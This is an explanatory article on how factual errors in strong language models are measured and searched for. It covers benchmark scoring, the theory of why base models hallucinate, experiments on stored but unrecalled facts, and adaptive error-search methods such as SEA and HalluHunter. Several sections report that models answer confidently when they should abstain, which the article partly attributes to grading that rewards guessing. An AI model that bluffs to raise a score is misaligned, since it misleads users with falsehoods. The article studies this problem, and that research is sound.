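# Finding Factual Errors in Highly Accurate Language Models

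## What counts as a factual failure and what a high score measures

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns from a very large amount of text and picks up facts along with grammar, so people use it to look up things such as the boiling point of a chemical, the date of a treaty, or the name of a judge. Most of the answers are right, but the false ones are usually written in the same fluent, confident prose, which makes them hard to spot.

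Researchers who look for false answers call the model they test the target model. A factual error is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false according to a reliable source. A failing input is a prompt that the target model answers with a factual error. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

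The model could have replied that it did not know, which is called an abstention. An abstention does not help the user, but it is not an error either, and much of the confusion about factuality scores comes from different ways of counting abstentions.

### How a factuality benchmark works

Factuality is how well a model's statements match what reliable sources establish about the world. A factuality benchmark measures it with a fixed set of questions, a reference answer for each, and a grader (a person, program or model) that decides whether each response is correct. The score is an average over the questions.

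*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a widely used benchmark of 4,326 short questions. A human writer composed each question and its answer and linked to a supporting web page. The question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change, so writers asked "which city" instead of "where", and tied a question about a television character's partner to a particular season. A second person then answered without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed. To test a model, researchers ask it every question, and the grader, in this case another language model with written instructions, marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted.

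A benchmark's marking rules determine whether a hedged, declined or nearly correct answer counts as a failure. One SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect. A response that tells the user to look it up counts as not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a fourth grade, partially correct, for cases such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a model which does well on short questions may not do equally well in a long response containing dozens of claims.

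### Errors about the world and errors about a document

A model can be wrong about the world or about a text it has been given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the second kind of error with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. A reader can catch that mistake by comparing the summary with the article, without knowing anything about vaccines. But if the article had the year wrong, a summary that repeated the year would be faithful to the article and still be wrong about the world.

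A model that is good at sticking to a supplied document is not necessarily good at answering questions from memory, and vice versa. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills. OpenAI's o3 scored 36% on long responses that had to stick to a document and 57% on questions it had to answer from memory. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% on documents and 31% from memory.

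Hallucination, in the broad sense, means a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word for confident, plausible falsehoods. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for limiting it to output that is inconsistent with the input (intrinsic) or with the model's training data (extrinsic), and they treat factuality as a separate matter. Under their definition, a model that repeats a myth from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but does not give it more knowledge.

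That is a fair point for a developer, but it is less help to someone looking for false answers, since the myth misleads the user wherever it came from. The narrower definition is also hard for outsiders to apply because they rarely know what a model was trained on. Bang and colleagues drew their questions from Wikipedia and assumed that the models had seen it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

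Tests of knowledge about the world also differ in what the model may consult. In a closed-book test, it answers from what it learned in training, without web search or supplied documents. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, works this way to isolate stored knowledge. When search is available, the test measures a larger system that includes the search engine and the pages it returns, which is why Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% from memory and 73% on their search questions. The questions were different, so the gap does not isolate the effect of search, but it is large enough to show that a closed-book score is a poor guide to the accuracy of a product that can look things up.

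### Three error rates from one set of answers

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It gets 700 right and 60 wrong, and it abstains on 240.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Correct, of questions attempted | 700 / 760 | 92.1% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 60 / 760 | 7.9% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 60 / 300 | 20% |

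Researchers have called each of the three error rates a hallucination rate, so reported hallucination rates can differ even for the same thousand answers. Kalai and colleagues (in the 2026 paper) divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions, which gives 6%. Bang and colleagues divide by the number of questions the model did not refuse, which gives 7.9%. Jackson and colleagues divide by the number the model did not get fully right, including any partial answers, which gives 20%.

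The 6% is the chance that someone who asks such a question gets a false answer. When the model does answer, the chance that its answer is false is 7.9%. The 20% measures restraint. It is the share of questions the model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. This rate needs particular care with highly accurate models, because its denominator shrinks as they improve. A model with 990 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions is wrong on 0.8% of questions, but its hallucination rate by Jackson and colleagues' formula is 80%.

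Accuracy has the opposite defect, since it treats an abstention and a false answer alike. If the model in the table guessed at the 240 questions it skipped and got 40 right, its accuracy would rise from 70% to 74%, but its false answers would rise from 60 to 260. Two OpenAI models showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives abstention rates of 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for the older o4-mini. The older model was slightly more accurate, as Kalai and colleagues note, but more than three quarters of the answers it gave were wrong.

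One fix is to deduct points for errors. Wei and colleagues describe a score in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses however many points the tester chooses. With a penalty of 9, the cautious model in the example scores 700 − 540 = 160 points and the guessing one scores 740 − 2,340 = −1,600. The tester has to judge how harmful errors would be, and no single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

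### Why a score needs its questions named

All of these rates depend on which questions went into the test. An input distribution is the population of prompts, with their frequencies, that a score is meant to describe: for instance, everything that customers typed into a pharmacy's chatbot last month, with common questions counted as often as they came up. The failure rate is the probability that the model answers wrongly when a prompt is drawn from a stated input distribution. In symbols,

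failure rate = Σ μ(x) · e(x),

where the sum runs over all prompts x, μ(x) is the share of the population that prompt x makes up, and e(x) is the chance that the model answers x wrongly. Kalai and colleagues define the error rate in their theory in the same way, with μ as the prompt distribution. The model determines e. It has no influence on μ, which comes from the people who use the model or from whoever wrote the test.

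An accuracy figure is incomplete without the mix of questions it was measured on. For example, a model might always attempt an answer and err on 0.1% of questions about well-known facts and 30% of questions about obscure ones. It would be 97% accurate if one question in ten were obscure, 99.6% if one in a hundred were, and 85% if half were.

Published scores vary even more. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 was 97.5% accurate at recognising that a species did not exist when it was given 200 made-up Latin names and explicitly allowed to answer "NA". GPT-5 got 39% right on 6,000 closed-book questions that Jackson and colleagues designed so that only an expert in the field would know the answer. The two studies set different tasks and may also have used different model settings. A model's score can also change because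 the questions change. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of Jackson and colleagues' question set, dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, and most models' scores fell as a result.

Benchmark builders often choose difficult questions. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. For their closed-book test, Cheng and colleagues started from questions that reflect what users ask, favoured the less frequent topics, and then kept only the questions that none of five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) had answered correctly. This selection keeps a test useful for ranking strong models, but it means the resulting percentage is not the failure rate an ordinary user would see.

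*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of that wider set. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so if the benchmark is mostly hard trivia, it measures performance on hard trivia.

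A disputable calculation from 2026 shows what goes wrong when people skip this step. The startup Oumi ran the SimpleQA questions as Google searches and checked the AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places with its results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that the summaries were right 91% of the time in February, and extrapolated to millions of wrong answers every hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, put the total at about 225 billion false or misleading summaries a year, from a base of over 5 trillion searches. Both extrapolations apply an error rate from deliberately difficult questions to everything people type into Google. The rate for everyday searches is probably lower, but the 91% figure doesn't show by how much.

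### Searching for failures and estimating how common they are

Searching for failing inputs produces a list of them, while estimating how common they are produces a failure rate for a stated input distribution. Someone searching should ask questions wherever errors seem likely and drop any line of questioning that yields none. To estimate the rate, one must sample questions that represent the distribution, or know exactly how the sample departs from it and correct for that.

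A model that reliably gets 500 of a million equally common questions wrong has a failure rate of 0.05%. Suppose 400 of those 500 are among 2,000 questions about the opening dates of small railway stations. A tester who draws 1,000 questions at random from the million has about a 61% chance of seeing no errors. A tester who suspects the model is weak on railway stations and tries 1,000 of those questions will find around 200. Both tests are valid, but the first tester would be wrong to conclude that the model has no weak spots, and the second would be wrong to conclude that it fails 20% of the time overall.

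Evaluators outside factuality research make a similar distinction. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme that separates model testing, which checks whether a system performs as advertised, from red teaming and field tests with human users. Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. In NIST's programme it focuses on adversarial or malicious use, but an innocent question can also cause a factual failure.

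Rare errors are worth the effort to find because models give so many answers. At 99.9% accuracy a model makes 1,000 errors per million answers, and at 99.999% it makes 10. If every one of the 5 trillion yearly searches in Chandler's figure received one AI answer, a model with 99.999% accuracy would still give 50 million false answers a year. Yet at that accuracy, a random sample of 4,326 questions, the size of SimpleQA, would contain 0.04 errors on average, and about 96% of such samples would show a perfect score.

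## Why strong models still make factual errors, and on which facts

The tester who tried 1,000 railway questions found around 200 errors because most of the model's errors were about railways. If the same 500 errors were spread evenly over the million questions, 1,000 questions on any subject would contain half an error on average, and searching would work no better than random sampling. Searching helps only if errors cluster and the tester has some idea where. The theory of how models learn gives one reason to expect clusters, around facts that training text seldom or never mentions. Experiments give another, since models also fail on facts they have stored, more often with some ways of asking than with others.

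### Why a model trained on true statements still writes false ones

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to imitate a huge body of text and becomes a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues first consider the base model alone. They show that it will write falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors.

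The proof has to show that a model must make errors if it learns the general distribution of language, which is the aim of pretraining. A proof is needed because models that don't learn this distribution can avoid errors. For example, a program that answers "I don't know" to every question states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only copies its training text.

It does so by comparing writing with judging. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about when people were born, and divide them into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. Now set a yes-or-no test. Half of the test items are valid statements, which turn up as often as they do in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number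 of possible errors, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error. The model can also reject true statements because it gives them low probabilities. If its probabilities are realistic overall, it still writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. True statements can make up only a small part of that output (at most |V|/|E|), so the rest must be false.

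The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being realistic in this sense, which is a weak form of calibration. A forecaster who predicts rain on 30% of days passes a similar check if it rains on 30% of days. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

A base model must make errors wherever it cannot tell true statements from false ones. It seldom misspells words, because spelling follows patterns that help it recognize mistakes, but it makes errors about strangers' birthdays because they follow no pattern.

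### The birthday example

For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace the judging error with the singleton rate, which one could calculate from the training text. It is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If eight of ten birthday sentences give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give that of someone mentioned nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%.

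Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, always gives a date and never "unknown", and has a singleton rate of 20%. With N for the number of training examples and 364 wrong dates for each right one, the bound (which holds with at least 99% probability) is

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. With δ = 0, the base model must give a wrong date for at least 18% of birthday prompts. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that would err on at most 20.1% in this setting, so the bound is close to the best possible. They round the bound to a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the error rate should be at least 20%.

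The people mentioned only once matter because they help indicate how many others the text never mentions. If a birdwatcher's list is full of species seen only once, there are probably many species the birdwatcher has not seen yet. Alan Turing turned this reasoning into an estimator. A model could memorise the birthdays that appear once, and the one that Kalai and colleagues describe does, but when it names a date for a birthday that never appears in the text, it is right one time in 365.

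The result applies to a calibrated base model that does not always abstain when it lacks the answer. The theorem allows the training text to contain "I don't know", but a calibrated model abstains only about as often as such answers appear in that text, and in the example they never appear. A model that abstained on every unfamiliar name would escape the bound, but its δ would be large. Post-training can move a model in that direction, which is why Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models. They also assume that prompts come from the same distribution as the training examples. They admit that this is unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails.

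So the 18% is not a forecast for a finished product. The theory is more useful for identifying which facts models are likely to get wrong. The capitals of countries appear often in text, and models rarely get them wrong.

Rarity doesn't explain every error, though. Books and articles usually get several mentions each, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less well than a database would. Other errors come from how a model represents its input. In ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, probably because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1. Training text also contains falsehoods, which a model can learn however often they appear.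 Rarity doesn't help find popular myths, because they appear often.

### Why post-training leaves guesses in place

Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models often guess when they could abstain because of how benchmarks are graded. Right-or-wrong grading scores an abstention the same as an error, so even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They looked at ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine graded this way. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores.

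Deducting points for errors changes the calculation. If a correct answer still earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L, and the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than abstaining when

p > L/(1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. If it is 70% likely to be right, answering earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining both average 0 points. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds, but the 2026 version gives 3. The penalty of 9 in the previous section's example corresponds to a threshold of 90%.

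In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four strong models, using the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers also told the models in advance what the penalty for a wrong answer would be. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by declining every question.

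This shows that accuracy scores penalise a method that removes errors, and that strong models still answer when they should not. It does not show that the scores caused this behaviour, because the tests used finished models. Testing the cause would require training otherwise identical models under different marking schemes. Whatever the cause, anyone searching for errors can rely on models often answering questions they don't know the answer to.

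### Errors on facts the model can state

Models also make some errors on facts they know. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separated errors due to missing knowledge from errors on facts that the model had just shown it could state. The paper tested three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on two large question sets, TriviaQA (trivia) and Natural Questions (search-engine queries).

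The researchers tested whether a model could recall each fact by asking it the same question six times, each time after three worked examples. One answer was the model's most probable output, and the other five involved some randomness. A fact counted as known if all six answers matched the reference exactly, and as unknown if none did. About 66% of the TriviaQA facts and 31% of those in Natural Questions counted as known. At most about 5% of questions fell in between, and the researchers excluded them.

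They then asked the known questions again using four kinds of prompt, with ten prompts of each kind. None of the prompts contained false information.

| Prompt setting | What the prompt adds | Errors on known facts, TriviaQA | Errors on known facts, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Ordinary requests and assistant instructions | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
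| Persona | A speaker with a particular manner, such as a hesitant one | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | A story about a weak student who only needs to pass, with typing errors | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

A model could give a wrong answer even when instructed to be truthful. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after being asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

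Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models really held the facts by using steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. Steering adds no outside information, so it should help only where the model already holds the fact. On TriviaQA it corrected 13–21% of the errors on facts classed as known and 5–7% of the errors on those classed as unknown. This difference supports the distinction between known and unknown facts, although steering left most of the errors on "known" facts uncorrected.

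The 4–14% rates may slightly overstate the problem. The knowledge check gave the model three worked examples and the later prompts gave only one, so some lapses may come from having fewer examples. Exact matching also marks some correct answers wrong, although Simhi and colleagues found only one such case among the forty they inspected. The models tested are far weaker than current ones, so the rates do not carry over. But much stronger models have since also stated a fact under one prompt and missed it under another.

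### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked whether strong models fail to store facts or fail to recall them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight answers to each question. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. They counted it as known if the model could correctly answer four ordinary questions about it without that text. Two questions followed the article's direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

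The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer at once and 11–12% even when they could reason first ("thinking"). In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, storage failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

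The test for stored facts is easier than the test for known facts, which inflates the contrast. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that got each of the four questions right 93% of the time, independently, would "know" only 75% of the facts. A hundred words of lead-in could also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers and switched thinking off for this part. Wikipedia also covers relatively prominent facts, so a model may well store nearly all of those and still store nothing about obscure matters such as last year's parish council minutes.

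The comparison between rare and popular facts is more reliable, because both were tested the same way. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the article's direction and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

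Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded like the article with natural rewordings and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests, which seems to conflict with the HACK study. But they compared overall performance, and a new wording can make some answers wrong and others right without changing the average. In the HACK study, Simhi and colleagues started with questions that the model had just answered correctly six times, so changing the prompt could only make the answers worse. Rewording may therefore be a reasonable way to find individual inputs that the model gets wrong, even if no wording is harder in general.

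### Where each kind of error sends a search

Strong models are most likely to lack knowledge of facts that few texts mention and that can't be worked out from other facts, such as exact dates, the names of minor office-holders, and figures from a single local record. Questions about invented people or places are the extreme case, since there are no facts to learn. One error of this kind probably means there are others on related facts, because a model that has missed an obscure source has missed everything that only that source records.

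To find failed recall, the tester can instead start from facts the model has demonstrably learned and change how the question is asked, for example by reversing it. Multiple-choice questions would miss many of these failures. Testing rare facts also helps, and may help more as models improve. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts to about 83% and of popular ones to about 96%. The gap in percentage points shrank, but the failure rate on rare facts rose from 2.4 times the rate on popular ones to about 4 times. Reversing questions became less useful with thinking, when GPT-5 failed on about 7% of reverse questions and 5% of direct ones. For a model that reasons before it answers, rare facts therefore seem more likely to expose errors than reversed questions.

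Thinking can also help a tester judge whether a model never stored a fact or stored it but failed to recall it. In models built to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, against 5–20% of those that were not stored. If an error disappears when the model thinks, the fact was probably stored, and reversed questions about similar facts are worth trying. An error that persists is weaker evidence that the fact was not stored, since many recall failures persist too.

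Some clusters of errors have little to do with how rare a fact is. Testers need a list of known misconceptions to find errors that come from popular myths. For tasks that models are poorly suited to, such as letter counting or arithmetic, they need to vary the input systematically, because failures can concentrate on a few input values.

Simhi and colleagues found that 9–43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure, so a tester who looks only where the target model seems unsure will miss them. Testers also have to search the target model itself rather than rely on another model's errors, because when two models both knew the answers, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical.

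## Searching a knowledge base for facts a model gets wrong

A tester who has no particular weakness in mind can start from a knowledge base, a large store of facts such as Wikipedia, and use the model's wrong answers to decide which facts to try next. The knowledge base also supplies the reference answers, so nobody has to research them.

Testers can rarely ask a model about everything in a knowledge base. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used a copy of Wikipedia with 7.1 million documents, divided into 28.8 million paragraphs. Asking one question per paragraph, at one question per second, would take eleven months. They therefore worked with a query budget, a limit on the number of model calls or the amount of money a search may use. Their method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), tries to find as many errors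 as possible within that budget.

### How stochastic error ascent works

Let K be the set of all paragraphs in the store, and let e(p) be the share of questions about paragraph p that the target model gets wrong. SEA looks for a set of paragraphs S, taken from K, that makes

Σ e(p), summed over the paragraphs p in S,

as large as possible while cost(S) ≤ B, where B is the budget. The difficulty is that nobody knows e(p) until the model has answered questions about p, and asking those questions uses up the budget. SEA gets round this by assuming that paragraphs on similar subjects have similar error rates. The name comes from a standard mathematical technique, stochastic ascent, which climbs towards a maximum by using random samples to judge which way is up.

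In an invented example, SEA begins with a random batch of 200 paragraphs and has a language model write five multiple-choice questions from each. The target model answers without seeing the paragraphs. It does well on most paragraphs, but on one about the building of a small Norwegian lighthouse it gets the year, the engineer and the height of the tower wrong.

SEA then looks for paragraphs similar to those that caused errors. An embedding model turns each text p into a list of numbers v(p), so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is

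sim(p, q) = v(p)·v(q) / (|v(p)| |v(q)|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. For each paragraph q that caused errors, SEA retrieves the paragraphs p with the highest sim(p, q). It does this in two stages, first picking out similar documents and then the most similar paragraphs inside them, which saves comparing q with all 28.8 million paragraphs.

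In the first guided round, the lighthouse paragraph leads to articles on other Norwegian lighthouses and to one on a shipping company that supplied them. From these, SEA picks the passages on construction and leaves out the ones on tourism. The model gets about half of the new lighthouse questions wrong and misses one question about the shipping company.

SEA records this in a graph, with an arrow from each paragraph that caused an error to the paragraphs it led to. In the second guided round, the lighthouse trail reaches Sweden and Iceland and keeps producing errors, while the shipping trail reaches other shipping companies, where the model makes no mistakes. SEA prunes the shipping trail, because a paragraph whose descendants cause few errors is unlikely to lead to more, and uses the rest of the budget elsewhere. When the budget runs out, the search stops, and the tester can use the graph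 as a first sketch of a failure mode, which is a group of failing inputs that share a pattern or cause. Here the pattern is the construction history of Nordic lighthouses.

### What SEA found, and against what

Song and colleagues ran SEA on eight models and compared it with two earlier methods. On average, the models got 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's, so SEA found about 27% more errors with the same number of questions.

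*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) also uses earlier errors to choose later questions, but it searches over topics instead of paragraphs. One language model proposes topics, such as the timeline of the Second World War, and writes questions using the relevant Wikipedia articles. The target model answers without the articles. Before proposing more topics, the first model is given the target model's accuracy on each earlier topic.

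AutoBencher's goal is a good benchmark, though, and errors are only part of that. It chooses the final topic by a score,

novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability,

where novelty is high if the topic ranks models in an unexpected order, and separability is high if it spreads their scores apart. Li and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10. They also accept only topics whose Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views, which rules out most small lighthouses. Some of SEA's lead over AutoBencher may therefore come from SEA being free to go wherever errors are most frequent, including places few readers visit.

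Li and colleagues provide better evidence that following errors helps, because they ran their method with and without the running list. The list raised the error rate of the best model tested from 26% to 44% in history, from 21% to 32% in economics and from 14% to 48% in science. Song and colleagues similarly replaced SEA's guided choice with random selection and concluded that the guidance contributes to its results.

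The second comparison is much harder to interpret. Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, which has no knowledge base. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes the method. One model acts as a scientist and invents kinds of task for another model, or for itself, including logic puzzles, programming and legal questions. In 5,000 attempts at inventing tasks for itself, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced 1,330 that were new enough to keep. One task it failed was to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat".

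The two methods therefore count different things. Automated Capability Discovery counts kinds of task that the model consistently fails, and it discards proposals that resemble earlier ones. SEA counts paragraphs on which the model makes many errors, and it searches for more like them. Fifty paragraphs about lighthouses could add fifty to SEA's total, while fifty similar tasks would add about one to Automated Capability Discovery's. This difference also affects the claim that SEA's cost per error was 599 times lower. Neither ratio measures how much a developer would learn about a model from each method.

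### Whether SEA's questions were sound

Human reviewers checked 1,000 of SEA's questions against the paragraphs they came from, and Song and colleagues report that the quality was high. This check can catch a question that the paragraph doesn't answer or a reference answer that contradicts it, but not a mistake in Wikipedia itself, because the reviewers did not look beyond the paragraph. If Wikipedia has a date wrong, a model that gives the correct date would be marked wrong.

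Another result in the paper casts more doubt on the quality of the questions. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the source paragraphs for questions it had missed and asked them again. It got only 28.6% right, while guessing would get 25% on questions with four options. A model that merely failed to memorise a fact should usually be able to find it in the source paragraph, so many of these errors must have had another cause. Some questions may have required an inference that the model could not make, and others may have had unclear wording or a wrong reference answer.

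Reviewers could still have found the 1,000 questions good on the whole, because faulty questions are concentrated among the ones a model misses. If 5% of all questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model that knows the facts is marked wrong on every one of them, those questions make up 13% of its errors at an error rate of 38% and 83% at an error rate of 6%. The 5% is realistic, since Li and colleagues found that share of wrong answers when people checked AutoBencher's questions. So before reporting a list of errors from a highly accurate model, the tester has to check the errors themselves, not just a sample of all the questions.

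### HalluHunter: following errors through a graph of facts

A knowledge base can also store each fact separately. Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, stores facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Together the triplets form a knowledge graph, in which people, places and things are points and relations are the links between them. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, describes HalluHunter, which builds its questions from these triplets.

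HalluHunter uses rules to turn each triplet into a yes-no, multiple-choice, or open question. A yes-no question might ask whether Washington D.C. is the capital of the USA. Others substitute a wrong answer, such as London, to balance the number of yes and no answers. Multiple-choice questions take their wrong options from triplets with the same relation, so a question about one president's child lists other presidents' children as wrong options. Open questions have no options, and HalluHunter writes one only if the graph lists a single answer. It can also chain facts, as in "Where was Michelle Obama's spouse educated?"

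The first round is random. In each later round, HalluHunter goes through the previous questions and picks a successor for each:

- In one case out of five, it picks a fact whose relation has a poor record so far. If the model keeps failing on atomic masses, for instance, it gets another atomic mass.
- Otherwise, if the previous answer was wrong, it picks a fact about one of the ten subjects most similar to the previous one, judging similarity by their positions in the graph.
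- Otherwise, if the previous answer was right, it picks a fact at random.

SEA measures similarity only by what the text is about. HalluHunter also tracks the type of fact, which can matter because a model may correctly state where a physicist was born and when a chemist was born, but consistently get the binding energies of atomic nuclei wrong. GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 287 binding-energy questions (26%), compared with 78% of questions about genetic associations.

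Wang and colleagues tested nine models on facts from the humanities, social science, and science and mathematics. In each field, they ran one random round and five adaptive rounds, asking 1,000 questions of each kind per round. The table gives error rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, averaged over the three fields.

| Kind of question | GPT-4o, random round | GPT-4o, fifth adaptive round | Claude Sonnet 4, random round | Claude Sonnet 4, fifth adaptive round |
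|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no | 18% | 36% | 21% | 49% |
| Multiple-choice | 22% | 48% | 28% | 59% |
| Open | 53% | 90% | 51% | 87% |

The random round is a fair baseline because it used the same store, question rules and grader as the adaptive rounds. The six rounds used only a small part of each field's 500,000 or more triplets, so running out of easy facts does not explain why the adaptive rounds got harder. Using earlier errors to guide the search roughly doubled the error rate on yes-no and multiple-choice questions, with most of the increase in the early rounds. Across all models and question types, average accuracy fell from 61% to 48% in the first adaptive round and reached 37% in the fifth.

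A search like this could get stuck in one small part of the graph. Wang and colleagues measured coverage as the share of the remaining points that were one link away from a subject or object they had asked about. After 5,000 questions, coverage averaged 0.47 for the adaptive method and 0.41 for random selection, although random selection did as well or better in social science. This suggests that the adaptive search did not get stuck. However, a point counts as covered even when only its neighbour has appeared in a question, so these figures do not mean that HalluHunter had tested nearly half of the facts.

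The error rates on open questions need adjusting. A program compared each answer with the reference and marked it wrong if the two were not similar enough in meaning. In a sample of 500 answers that people had also judged, the program caught 98% of the wrong answers, but 22% of those it marked wrong were right. This means it marked about a quarter of the correct answers wrong. If that rate held throughout, GPT-4o's error rate on open questions in the random round was closer to 39% than 53%. The 90% error rate in the last round would hardly change, because few of those answers were right.

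HalluHunter also counts an abstention as an error, and its prompts tell the model to answer without explanation, so some of the "errors" could be refusals to guess. That may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 got only 45% of the yes-no questions in social science right in the last round. A model that only guessed would get about 50%, so the search must have collected refusals, misconceptions or questions with faulty answers. Faulty answers are possible because Wikidata is incomplete, and an option that HalluHunter treats as false may be a true fact that nobody has entered.

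### Whether errors found on one model carry over to another

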